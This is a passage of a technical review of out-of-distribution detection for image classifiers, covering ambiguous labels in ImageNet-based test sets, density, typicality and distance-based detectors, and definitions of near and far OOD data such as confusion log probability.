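A picture can have two correct labels, only one of which is in the label set. "Scuba diver" is a class in both ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K, but "aqualung", a breathing apparatus for divers, is a class only in ImageNet-21K. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky report that nearly all the pictures in both classes show a diver wearing an aqualung. Such a picture is ID if it is labeled "scuba diver" and OOD if it is labeled "aqualung". A search for related categories wouldn't find this overlap, because neither term is broader than the other.

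Violins and violas are a different problem. Each instrument has one correct name, but people can hardly tell them apart without comparing their sizes side by side. If the label set includes "violin" but not "viola", a picture of a viola is OOD, but the person labeling it may not be able to tell.

Bitterwolf and colleagues discuss a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. "Orange" is an ImageNet-1K class, but "flying fox" is not. They count an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any ID class, even in the background, so this photograph is ID. In its source dataset, it was labelled "flying fox" and counted as OOD. Under that label, a strong classifier's detector was marked wrong because the classifier recognised the oranges with high confidence. A weaker classifier predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so its detector was credited with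 a correct rejection.

Other labelling rules give different results. The table shows these for this photograph and for a deer on a road among cars, where the classifier has a class for cars but not for deer.

| Labelling rule | Flying fox with oranges | Deer among cars |
|---|---|---|
| Label the main object | OOD | OOD if the deer is the main object |
| ID if any known object is visible | ID | ID |
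| OOD if any unknown object is visible | OOD | OOD |
| Label each region separately | Bat OOD, oranges ID | Deer OOD, cars ID |

Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if it contains no known object. This rule suits a classifier that may name any object it recognises. It would be a bad rule for a self-driving car, because almost every road scene contains something known and so would not count as OOD even with an unknown deer in it. The opposite rule, which counts an image as OOD if it contains any unknown object, would flag nearly every cluttered photograph.

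Labelling by region avoids both problems, but it requires a model that judges parts of an image. *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation* (2018) tested such models by pasting animals into road scenes. The benchmark in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) consists of 111 real images, each with a mask that separates its ID regions from its OOD regions.

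A system can also fail on a picture that contains only known classes. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) gives the example of a system that looks for dangerous objects and receives a picture of a knife and a hat. If it answers "hat", it has correctly identified the hat but missed the knife. The picture is ID under the class-based definition, so a detector built on that definition isn't meant to flag it.

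These ambiguities affect a large share of the images in some test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD datasets commonly used with ImageNet-1K. Excluding unclear images, they found ID objects in 59.5% of those from Places, a set of scenes, and in 57% of those from Species, a set of living things. In a set of plants from the iNaturalist website, the share was 2.5%. Some classes overlapped, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the class was new but the picture also contained a known object, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky.

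Conversely, ID datasets contain OOD images. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1K and left 2,597 without a class. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) had two people review each of these images, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. The reviewers could consult a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar ID classes. They accepted an image as OOD only if they could name what it showed and saw no ID object in it.

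The reviewers judged 655 images OOD and 962 ID, and left 980 undecided. One of the OOD images shows a Denison barb, a small fish labelled an electric ray in ImageNet. The undecided images make up only about 2% of the validation set, so most pictures are much easier to judge. Even definite verdicts on the hard images were unreliable. The reviewers found an ID object in 197 of the 474 images that the earlier project had marked as belonging to no ImageNet class.

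All 655 images are OOD by class even though they come from ImageNet, the standard source of ID images. More than half show a close relative of the class in their ImageNet label, such as another breed or a near-identical instrument. *ICONIC-444* criticises two earlier ImageNet-based test sets for not letting researchers control how fine such distinctions are.

### Open-set recognition

Open-set recognition uses the class-based definition. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) credits a 2013 paper by Scheirer and colleagues with formalising the task. *OpenOOD* (2022) sets out the task's vocabulary, in which classes present in training are "known known classes" and test classes that match none of them are "unknown unknown classes".

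Open-set tests usually split one dataset by class, so the detector can't succeed merely by recognising that an image comes from a different source. Ahmed and Courville recommend a similar test in which each class in turn is the unknown one. They also propose harder versions with closely related classes, such as six kinds of spider. They advise against relying on a single split, because its choice of classes may happen to favour one method.

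Splitting by class leaves open how broad a class is. If "dog" is known and "cat" is unknown, the test includes the dog-versus-vehicle case, with a few more classes. Wang and colleagues argue that small datasets such as CIFAR-10, which have no explicit hierarchy, are poorly suited to defining semantic shift.

They also dispute the view that open-set recognition and OOD detection are the same task, arguing that the first deals with semantic shift and the second with covariate shift. They ran methods from both fields on six OOD datasets and four open-set tests, and methods that did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the other. With an ordinary classifier, MSP averaged an AUROC of 0.934 on the OOD datasets and 0.889 on the open-set tests. The maximum logit score, which comes from open-set research and uses the largest raw output instead of the largest probability, averaged 0.944 and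 0.903.

These results don't support a split between semantic and covariate shift, because both kinds of test involve new classes. All six OOD datasets contain only classes that are absent from CIFAR-10, and their images also come from a different source. Reserving the term "OOD detection" for covariate shift, as proposed, would also go against common usage. Rozumnyi and colleagues note that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, especially when the OOD images look similar to the known classes.

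The clearest remaining difference is purpose. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky observe that work on OOD detection often aims to prevent a model's failures, even when it defines OOD by new classes. Preventing failures can conflict with finding new classes. A biologist looking for unknown species wants to find every new class, but the operator of a safety system may care more about a known object that the model is about to misidentify.

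### The intended distribution

Kaur and colleagues distinguish the training distribution from the *intended distribution*, which covers the images the classifier is supposed to handle. Suppose a classifier sorts birds into "sitting" and "flying", and all the sitting birds in its training data are in trees. The intended distribution also includes birds sitting on snow or water. To judge an image $x$, they consider only its semantically relevant part, $\text{rel}(x)$, which here is the bird. The image is OOD if $\text{rel}(x)$ has low probability under the intended distribution. A bird on snow is therefore ID, and a tree with no bird in it is OOD.

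This usually agrees with the disjoint-label definition, except for poor photographs. A cup in a very dark picture is still a cup, so its true class is in the label set, but Kaur and colleagues count such images as OOD because nobody can label them. *Domain Feature Collapse* suggests a way to reconcile the two definitions, by counting only labels that someone could work out from the image alone. The dark photograph then has no usable label, and neither does a picture of a viola that nobody can tell from a violin.

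Nobody has a sample from the intended distribution, so Kaur and colleagues estimate it by removing the background from the training images. A segmentation network assigns each pixel to a known class or to the background. The score is the average confidence over the pixels it assigns to known classes.

The researchers tried this on images that share a background with the training data but lack the relevant object. One classifier had learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and its OOD images showed water or land without birds. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, five existing detectors caught between 23% and 42% of these OOD images, while the new one caught 99%. For a classifier of grey and non-grey hair, the OOD images showed bald men, and the figures were 16% to 29% for the existing detectors and 74% for the new one. The bald men are OOD if "non-grey hair" means hair of another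 colour, but ID if it covers everyone without grey hair.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a segmentation network learns from labels for individual pixels, which an ordinary classifier doesn't have. But the method also did what the definition requires on the clear photographs by visually impaired people. The existing detectors tended to rank these photographs as more OOD than the COCO test images, which showed the same kinds of object, but the new method did not.

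Removing the background makes sense only when the task is to recognise objects. A scene classifier given the image of the kitchen with a bed in it needs both the bed and the room around it.

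## Far from the training data

The class-based definition requires decisions about the task, the breadth of each label and which objects in a picture count. Defining out-of-distribution inputs by their distance from the training data also requires a decision, because "far" can mean three different things.

An input can lie outside the support of the training distribution, meaning that some region around it has probability zero. It can also have low density $p(x)$, which is the probability per unit of volume around $x$. Density-based detectors flag inputs whose density is below a threshold. An input can also be distant, meaning that its distance to the training data, by some chosen measure, exceeds a threshold.

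Suppose a source spreads 99.9% of its values evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 0.1% evenly between 10 and 11. The training set contains a million values from this source.

| New value | Outside the support? | Density | Distance to the nearest training value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 0.999 | Almost 0 |
| 1.01 | Yes | 0 | About 0.01 |
| 5 | Yes | 0 | About 4 |
| 10.5 | No | 0.001 | About 0.0005 |

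With thresholds of 0.01 for density and 0.1 for distance, 10.5 is OOD only by density, because values near it are rare but the training set still includes about a thousand of them. The value 1.01 is OOD by support and density but not by distance, and only 5 is OOD by all three. Distance also depends on the reference point. The average training value is 0.51, and 10.5 is farther from that average than 5 is.

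Support gives the sharpest boundary but is hard to use. Some distributions, like the earlier example of $N(0,1)$, have no points outside their support. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that CIFAR-10 photographs and images of house numbers may well have separate supports, but adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either set makes the supports overlap. Most detectors therefore rely on density or distance.

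### House numbers with high density

Bishop's low-density test worked on data with 16 dimensions. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072, because each of its 32 × 32 pixels has three colour values. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on such images. They trained Glow, a network that can compute an exact density for any image, on CIFAR-10. Then they compared the densities of unseen CIFAR-10 photographs with those of photographs of house numbers.

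They measured density in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of dimensions, so a lower figure means a higher density. The CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions, this gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A detector that flags low densities would therefore reject the CIFAR-10 photographs before the house numbers.

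The same thing happened with two other types of generative model, and with a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. Images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers, so the effect did not occur in reverse.

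Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use a one-dimensional example to argue that none of this is paradoxical. Suppose the training data come from $N(0,1)$ and the OOD data from $N(0,0.01)$, which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. The OOD values cluster around 0, where the training density peaks, so their average log-density under $N(0,1)$ is about −0.92, compared with −1.42 for the training data. A detector that flags low densities has an AUROC of about 0.06, far worse than guessing, and an FPR@95 of 100%. Flagging high densities instead would raise the AUROC to 0.94, but the reversed detector would do just as badly as the original if the OOD values were widely scattered.

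When $p$ is $N(0,1)$ and the other source $q$ also has a mean of 0, the gap in average log-density depends only on the variance of $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p(x)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sigma_q^2\right)$$

Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate version of this for images. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less in all three colour channels. In the red channel, the variance summed over all pixels is 49.6 for house numbers and 61.9 for CIFAR-10. The formula therefore predicts a higher density for house numbers. It also predicts that reducing the variance of any set of images will raise their density, which happened when the researchers made images greyer. The derivation covers only a simplified version of Glow, but that version also gave house numbers a higher density.

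The one-dimensional example is less worrying than the images. A value of 0.05 from the narrow source isn't far from the training data in any of the three senses, and it counts as OOD only because of where it came from. But house numbers look nothing like photographs of frogs and lorries, so a measure that places them close to the training data doesn't measure what people mean by "far".

### A centre that almost no data come from

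In many dimensions, high density does not even mean that the source often produces similar inputs. Take vectors of 1,000 independent values, each from $N(0,1)$. The density of a vector $x$ depends only on its length $\lVert x \rVert$, the distance from the origin:

$$p(x) = (2\pi)^{-500}\, e^{-\lVert x \rVert^2/2}$$

The density of a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is highest at the origin, where all 1,000 values are 0. The squared length of a random vector is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is usually close to 1,000, and nearly all vectors have a length between 29 and 34. The density at the origin is about $10^{217}$ times the density at a vector of typical length, yet the chance of drawing a vector within 20 units of the origin is below one in $10^{68}$.

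This is because a ball with a radius of 20 in 1,000 dimensions has only about $10^{-199}$ times the volume of one with a radius of 31.6, and the higher density near the centre doesn't make up for the difference. Zhang and Wischik conclude that low density is not the same as a lack of samples.

Distance to the nearest training example has the same flaw here. Two random vectors are usually about 45 units apart, but the origin is only about 32 units from each. A nearest-neighbour detector would therefore score the origin as more typical of the training data than a new vector from the training source.

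### Density depends on the units

Density also changes with the way someone records the data. Suppose $x$ is the brightness of a light, spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that every value has a density of 1. If an instrument records $x^2$ instead, it squeezes the low values together and spreads the high ones apart. For a reversible change of scale $f$, the new density is

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

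which for squaring is $1/(2x)$. Another instrument might measure darkness, $1-x$, and record its square.

| Brightness | Density of $x$ | Density of $x^2$ | Density of $(1-x)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.56 | 5 |

All three columns describe the same lights, and an engineer can recover the exact brightness from each recording. But a detector that flags densities below 0.6 would flag the bright light with one instrument, the dim light with another, and neither with the third.

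Le Lan and Dinh prove, much more generally, that for almost any ranking of inputs, a continuous, reversible recoding can make their densities follow that ranking. In two or more dimensions, a recoding can even swap the densities of two chosen inputs while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They argue that, with unlimited data, a detector should classify an object the same way however it is recorded, because the object hasn't changed. Density doesn't meet this requirement, even when the model has learned the density perfectly.

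The usual pixel format results from decisions about sensors, image processing and file storage, not from an effort to make strange images stand out. So although nobody would choose a recoding designed to fool a detector, the proof still shows that density's success would depend on a format chosen for other reasons. It doesn't show that density must fail on ordinary images.

A continuous, reversible recoding of the inputs doesn't change which ones lie outside the support of the training distribution. It does change distances, often as much as it changes densities.

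### Bad models or a bad test?

A different explanation for the house numbers is that the models had learned the wrong density. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that we should expect this when the model cannot represent the true distribution. For example, suppose the training values form two narrow clusters, at −1 and 1, and we fit a single normal distribution to them. The best fit has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its density peaks at 0, where there are no data.

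*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a different test using densities from this kind of model worked well where the low-density test had failed. The earlier failures were therefore not clear evidence that the models were badly fitted.

Both explanations may be partly right. A bad fit can give OOD inputs a high density, but so can a perfect fit, as the normal distributions above show. Nobody knows the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs, so it is hard to say how much each cause contributed to the original result.

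### Typicality

One remedy is to flag densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. In the 1,000-dimensional example, this would flag the origin. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the idea into a test for batches of inputs. They first compute the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training data, which estimates a quantity $H$ called the entropy. A batch of $M$ inputs counts as OOD if its own average is too far from $H$:

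$$\left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \; - \; H \right| > \epsilon$$

To set $\epsilon$, they draw many batches of ID data that the model has not seen and choose a value that very few of the batches exceed.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while flagging only about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It did worse on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, flagging only about 20% of batches even when they contained 150 images. When the researchers trained Glow on faces and tested it on CIFAR images, the CIFAR average was closer to $H$ than the average for unseen faces, so no value of $\epsilon$ could separate the two.

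Li and colleagues object that an input can be typical in one respect and atypical in another. The vector of 1,000 ones passes the typicality test because its length is exactly the expected $\sqrt{1000}$, about 31.6. But its values average 1, while the average of 1,000 values from $N(0,1)$ is almost always within 0.1 of 0. The origin has a perfectly typical average of 0 but a very atypical length, also 0. The result of a typicality test therefore depends on which properties its designer chooses to check.

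The version based on density settles this choice, since density depends only on length for this distribution. But it has the same problem with units. Le Lan and Dinh show that a reversible recoding can make the training distribution uniform, so that every input has the same density and the test never flags anything.

### Far compared with what?

Zhang and Wischik recommend comparing the training density $p$ with the density $q$ of an explicit alternative source. The likelihood ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ was the best possible score in the earlier example with $N(0.5,1)$, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that in general no other score catches more inputs from $q$ at the same rate of false alarms. The ratio also doesn't depend on the units. Recording $x^2$ instead of $x$ multiplies both densities at $x = 0.1$ by five, so their ratio stays the same.

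Li and colleagues show how this can differ from low density with an example in which the training data come from $N(0,1)$ and the OOD data from $N(2,1)$. A detector that knows only the training density flags values far from 0 in either direction, while one that uses the likelihood ratio, here $e^{2x-2}$, flags only high values. The table gives the AUROC of each score and also covers the case where the OOD data lie on the other side of 0.

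| Score | OOD data from $N(2,1)$ | OOD data from $N(-2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| True training density | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Likelihood ratio for $N(2,1)$ | 0.921 | 0.079 |

A very bad model of the training data can match the likelihood ratio as a detector. For example, a normal distribution with its mean far below 0 has a density that falls steadily across the range of the data, so it also flags high values, and its AUROC approaches 0.921. So a more accurate density model is not necessarily a better detector.

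The second column shows the risk of choosing the wrong alternative. The true density is a safer choice when nobody knows which side the OOD data will come from. If they come from both sides equally often, the likelihood ratio ranks values by their distance from 0, just as the true density does. Low density is then the best possible test, but only because of that assumption.

Bishop had already described such an assumption, that the alternative source has the same density everywhere in some region. The likelihood ratio is then a constant divided by $p(x)$, so ranking inputs by it is the same as ranking them by low density. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that low density gives the best possible AUROC under this assumption. They also suggest that it may always be possible to transform the data so that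 the OOD inputs become uniform, but leave this for future work. Finding such a transformation seems to require knowing a lot about the OOD inputs.

This assumption is strange for images, because a source that is uniform over all possible pixel values chooses every colour value independently and at random, which produces something like the static on an untuned television. Flagging low densities is the best way to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from static, but that gives no reason to expect the method to work on house numbers.

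Zhang and Wischik show that several later methods amount to choosing a more realistic alternative:

- **Other images.** Researchers collect a large, varied set of images and use it to represent what the detector might meet.
- **Damaged training images.** Random changes destroy the main content but keep the background statistics, so the ratio mostly reflects the content.
- **A file compressor.** The alternative gives a high density to images that compress well. This cancels much of the advantage that simple images, such as house numbers, have under the training model.
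- **A local model.** A second model learns only the relations between nearby pixels, so the ratio reflects larger structures.

They propose to define semantics in the same way, as the features that the training data have and the alternative lacks. This removes the need for a separate account of what a picture means, but it makes semantics depend on the choice of alternative. If the alternative consists of sketches of dogs, the semantics of dog photographs will include their texture and colour. If it consists of photographs of wolves, the semantics will include whatever separates dogs from wolves. An input is therefore OOD relative to both the training data and an alternative, so a tester who names only the training data has not fully defined OOD.

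### Choosing a space

A detector that measures distance from the training data doesn't need a description of what out-of-distribution inputs look like, but its designer has to choose a space in which to measure that distance. For images, the simplest choice is the straight-line distance between pixel values, which often doesn't match how people judge similarity.

The Euclidean distance between two images' pixel values can be large even when the images look the same. If a black-and-white image of 32 × 32 pixels has vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving the stripes one pixel to the side changes every pixel from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The distance between the original and the shifted image is $\sqrt{1024} = 32$, the largest possible. A plain grey image differs from the original by only 0.5 at each pixel, so it is closer, at a distance of 16, even though it has no stripes.

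Sensitivity to pixels can still be useful for detecting faulty sensors and other changes in image quality. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) split each image into coarse structure and fine detail, then trained a model to predict the density of the detail given the structure. They report accurate detection of corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. The corrupted images show the same objects as the originals, so a detector that ignored fine detail could easily miss the corruption.

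To detect new kinds of object, researchers more often measure distance in a classifier's features, as the Mahalanobis score does. Training tends to bring together the features of images with the same label and separate those of images with different labels. A shifted image of a dog is then likely to stay close to the original, and a sketch of a dog may land near the photographs. But the features may leave out differences that don't help predict the labels. Training a classifier to separate dogs from cats does little to make it separate dogs from wolves, so the features of dogs and wolves may overlap.

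If the same photographs were labeled "indoors" and "outdoors" instead, a network trained on them would learn to group a dog on a sofa with a cat on a sofa, and a wolf in the snow with a husky in the snow. Changing the labels would change which images are far apart, so distance still depends on the decisions about tasks and classes that it was supposed to avoid.

Detection also depends on the formula for distance. Li and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score on an ImageNet classifier's features and gradually replaced the score's covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. As they did, the model fit the training features less and less well but got steadily better at detecting the new classes in the ImageNet-OOD test set.

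They also tried keeping only the directions in feature space that best separated ImageNet from a given OOD set. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. For one network, however, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on plants from iNaturalist. Choosing the right directions requires examples of the OOD data, so a good measure of distance, like a good use of density, depends on which OOD data the detector is meant to find.

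Self-supervised networks such as DINO and its successor DINOv2 learn features without labels. They typically learn to give similar features to different versions of the same image, made by cropping it or changing its colours, so the features depend on which changes the designers chose. If training includes strong changes of colour, the features become less sensitive to colour, and a detector that uses them may miss a fault in a camera's colour sensor. CLIP learns from captions instead, so its features reflect what people tend to write about pictures.

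Larger networks of this kind separate more classes, but not perfectly. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples from both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, using the features of the largest DINOv2 model, and its AUROC still stayed below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might reduce it. The term "training data" is also ambiguous for these networks. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, so an object missing from ImageNet may still have been common among them.

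Another example from Li and colleagues shows why some grouping is unavoidable. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with equal numbers of dogs and cats overall. Each dog breed makes up one image in 2,000, and each cat breed one in 20. A model that learns how common each breed is will rate every cat as 100 times more probable than every dog. The data alone don't determine the right grouping, which depends on what the model is meant to detect. To detect other animals, it should use only the groups "dog" and "cat", which are equally common, but to detect a new breed, it needs the finer groups.

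### Recent results with diffusion models

Diffusion models are now a popular way to model the training distribution, and recent tests with them also show how much the choice of space matters. Järve and colleagues trained one on the features of an ordinary classifier instead of on pixels. The resulting density had an AUROC of 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, and 0.731 with the two sets swapped. They claim only that density in feature space is competitive with leading detectors. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) also applies diffusion models to representations.

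An AUROC of 0.869 for single images is a clear advance on the 2019 typicality test, which missed most batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. Part of the improvement may be due to labels, because the features came from a classifier trained with CIFAR-10 labels. The result therefore doesn't show that using pixels was the only problem with earlier density tests.

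Without such features, a powerful diffusion model can still fail as a detector. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, scoring each image by the size of the model's errors in predicting noise. This worked reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on textures. The model often restored noisy texture images accurately, although it had never trained on them. A model that generalises this well also makes small errors on unfamiliar images, so the size of its errors no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

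Jaziri and colleagues show why their method, DISC, takes several measurements. They trained a diffusion model on butterflies and measured how closely its output matched the input at different stages of removing noise. A measure of local structure separated flipped and partly blacked-out images from ordinary butterflies. A measure based on another network's features responded more strongly to CIFAR images and changed less for the blacked-out ones. They point out that an adversarial image, altered slightly to mislead a classifier, can be almost identical to the original in pixels but produce very different features. A few black pixels can change the pixel values substantially but leave the features similar, so a detector that compares only pixels or only features may miss one of these changes.

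## Near and far out-of-distribution data

Although distance depends on the choice of space, many benchmarks sort their OOD test sets into "near" and "far" and report a score for each. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel et al., 2020) gives a practical reason for separating the two. A system that detects diseases will often encounter patients with unusual combinations of diseases (near-OOD), but seldom a completely broken sensor (far-OOD). A detector that catches only broken sensors could therefore do well on an easy benchmark and be of little use in a hospital.

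Researchers agree that near-OOD data resembles the training data more than far-OOD data does, but they use at least four kinds of resemblance.

### Four meanings of "near"

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) distinguish near-OOD from far-OOD data by how closely its classes are related to the training classes. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, they count CIFAR-10 as near-OOD, because both contain animals and vehicles, and house numbers as far-OOD. Mukhoti and colleagues use appearance instead, so their near-OOD images look like the training images but show something else. In *COOkeD*, near-OOD data has only a semantic shift, while far-OOD data also has a significant covariate shift. Winkens and colleagues measure how easily a classifier confuses the new data with the known classes.

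These meanings often agree, but not always. For example, a dolphin looks much like a shark, but a biological hierarchy places it closer to a cow. The table applies each meaning to three images for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has dogs and cats but no leopards or fruit. The leopard and orange photographs come from CIFAR-100, whose images are similar in style to CIFAR-10's.

| Image | Related classes | Similar appearance | Semantic shift only | Easily confused |
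|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard photograph | Near | Near | Near | Near |
| Orange photograph | Far | Far | Near | Far |
| Leopard cartoon | Near | Far | Far | Depends on the classifier |

The orange is near-OOD only in the third sense. It belongs to a new and unrelated class, but the style of the photograph hasn't changed.

### Confusion log probability

Winkens and colleagues wanted a number for how near a test set is. Open-set researchers already had a measure based on how many test classes were missing from training, but it ignored how similar the classes look. Distances between pixel values could identify only nearly identical images. The alternative they proposed, confusion log probability (CLP), uses classifiers that have learned both the ID and the OOD classes:

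1. Combine the labelled ID and OOD datasets, keeping all the classes of both.
2. Train several classifiers on the combined data. Winkens and colleagues trained five, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, a set of scenes called Places365 and random noise, with 486 classes in all.
3. Give the classifiers OOD images that they have not seen, and average their probabilities for each class.
4. For each image, add up the averaged probabilities of the ID classes.
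5. Average these sums over all the OOD images and take the logarithm.

If $p^j(k \mid x)$ is the probability that classifier $j$ gives to class $k$, and there are $N$ classifiers, the averaged probability is

$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p^j(k \mid x)$$

For a set $D$ of OOD images and a set $\mathcal{C}_{in}$ of ID classes,

$$\text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{k \in \mathcal{C}_{in}} c_k(x)\right)$$

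Suppose the ID classes are "dog" and "cat", and the OOD set is three photographs of wolves. If the classifiers give "dog" and "cat" a combined probability of 0.30 for the first wolf, 0.10 for the second and 0.05 for the third, the average is 0.15, and the CLP is its natural logarithm, about −1.9. A CLP of 0 would mean that the classifiers were certain every wolf was a dog or a cat, and lower values mean that the OOD data is farther from the ID data.

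Winkens and colleagues computed CLP separately for each OOD class and reported the lowest and highest values. The table also gives the AUROC of a detector based on distance in feature space, first with ordinary training and then with their method, which uses contrastive training. Contrastive training teaches a network to give similar features to altered versions of the same image and different features to different images.

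| ID data | OOD data | CLP range | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.813 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | −13.1 to −4.0 | 0.820 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | −12.3 to −7.6 | 0.962 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | −15.7 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 0.639 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | −12.1 to −4.4 | 0.518 | 0.820 |
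| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | −8.6 to −6.4 | 0.878 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | −15.1 | 0.539 | 0.999 |

In the first row, with natural logarithms, the chance of passing for a CIFAR-10 class ranges from 45% for the most confusing CIFAR-100 class to 0.06% for the least confusing. The most confusing house-number digit has a 0.05% chance, so some of CIFAR-100 is about as far from CIFAR-10 as some house numbers are. Winkens and colleagues therefore call the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pair both near and far. Swapping these two datasets gives a much narrower range, because CLP then measures how often CIFAR-10 images pass for CIFAR-100 classes.

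A single CLP for a whole dataset would hide this variety. If half the images have a 20% chance of confusion and the other half 0.01%, the average is about 10% and the CLP is −2.3, so the dataset looks near even though half its images are far.

CLP is also a poor guide to how well a particular detector will do. Random noise is the farthest data from CIFAR-100 in the table, yet the detector with ordinary training barely beat guessing on it. The classifiers used for CLP could recognise noise easily because they had been trained on it, but the detector had not. CLP measures how well a network can separate two datasets after training on both, and a detector may have no training examples from one of them.

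The order of the datasets is uncertain at the far end. The classifiers make almost no mistakes there, so the order depends on tiny probabilities, and Winkens and colleagues acknowledge that it is only as reliable as those probabilities. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, their method improved AUROC most at the near end, by 18 points on images with CLP values between −5 and 0, but it still couldn't tell buses and pickup trucks from CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks.

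Later work has not always used CLP this way. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) instead computes one value for each ID class, using only that class's probability, and takes the lowest and highest values as the distance between two datasets. Its range describes which known classes attract the OOD images, so it is not comparable to the range from Winkens and colleagues, which describes which OOD classes are confusing.

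### Separating appearance from meaning

Mukhoti and colleagues argue that "near" and "far" are well defined only if nearness is measured independently of the model. They propose two kinds of similarity, perceptual (how alike images look) and semantic (how alike the depicted concepts are), and name each combination.

| | Semantically similar | Semantically different |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceptually similar** | In-distribution | Near OOD |
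| **Perceptually different** | Shifted | Far OOD |

In this scheme, a sketch of a dog is "shifted" rather than near or far.

To measure perceptual similarity, they compare the activations of a pretrained network at several layers, using a formula known to agree well with human judgements. For semantic similarity, they use disagreement among an ensemble of $T$ classifiers trained on the ID data:

$$I(x) \approx H\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y \mid x)\right] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big[p_t(y \mid x)\big]$$

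Here $H$ is entropy, which is 0 when a classifier gives one class all the probability and highest when it gives every class the same probability. Suppose one classifier gives a picture a 100% probability of showing a dog, and another gives it a 100% probability of showing a cat. Each has an entropy of 0, but their average is split evenly between the two classes, so $I(x) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. If both classifiers give each class 50%, $I(x) = 0$. The measure can therefore distinguish a strange picture from a blurred one that could show either a dog or a cat.

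This measure fails when the classifiers make the same mistake. If they are all certain that a wolf is a dog, $I(x)$ is 0 and the wolf counts as semantically similar to the training data. Nearness measured this way still depends on the models, though on several instead of one.

Mukhoti and colleagues used both measures to train image generators. For near-OOD data, the generator had to produce images that looked similar to the training images but made the ensemble disagree. They then discarded images that caused too little disagreement, because these might be ID, and images that caused too much. Leading detectors did consistently worse on the generated images than on the usual test sets, although models that did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the other.

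Two dimensions also make it easier to see why a single near-to-far scale doesn't work. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognise dogs from photographs might be given four new images, arranged in a grid. The grid uses style instead of overall appearance because a photographed house number looks nothing like a dog but is still a photograph.

| | Photograph | Cartoon |
|---|---|---|
| **Dog or close relative** | Wolf | Dog |
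| **Unrelated to dogs** | House number | Aeroplane |

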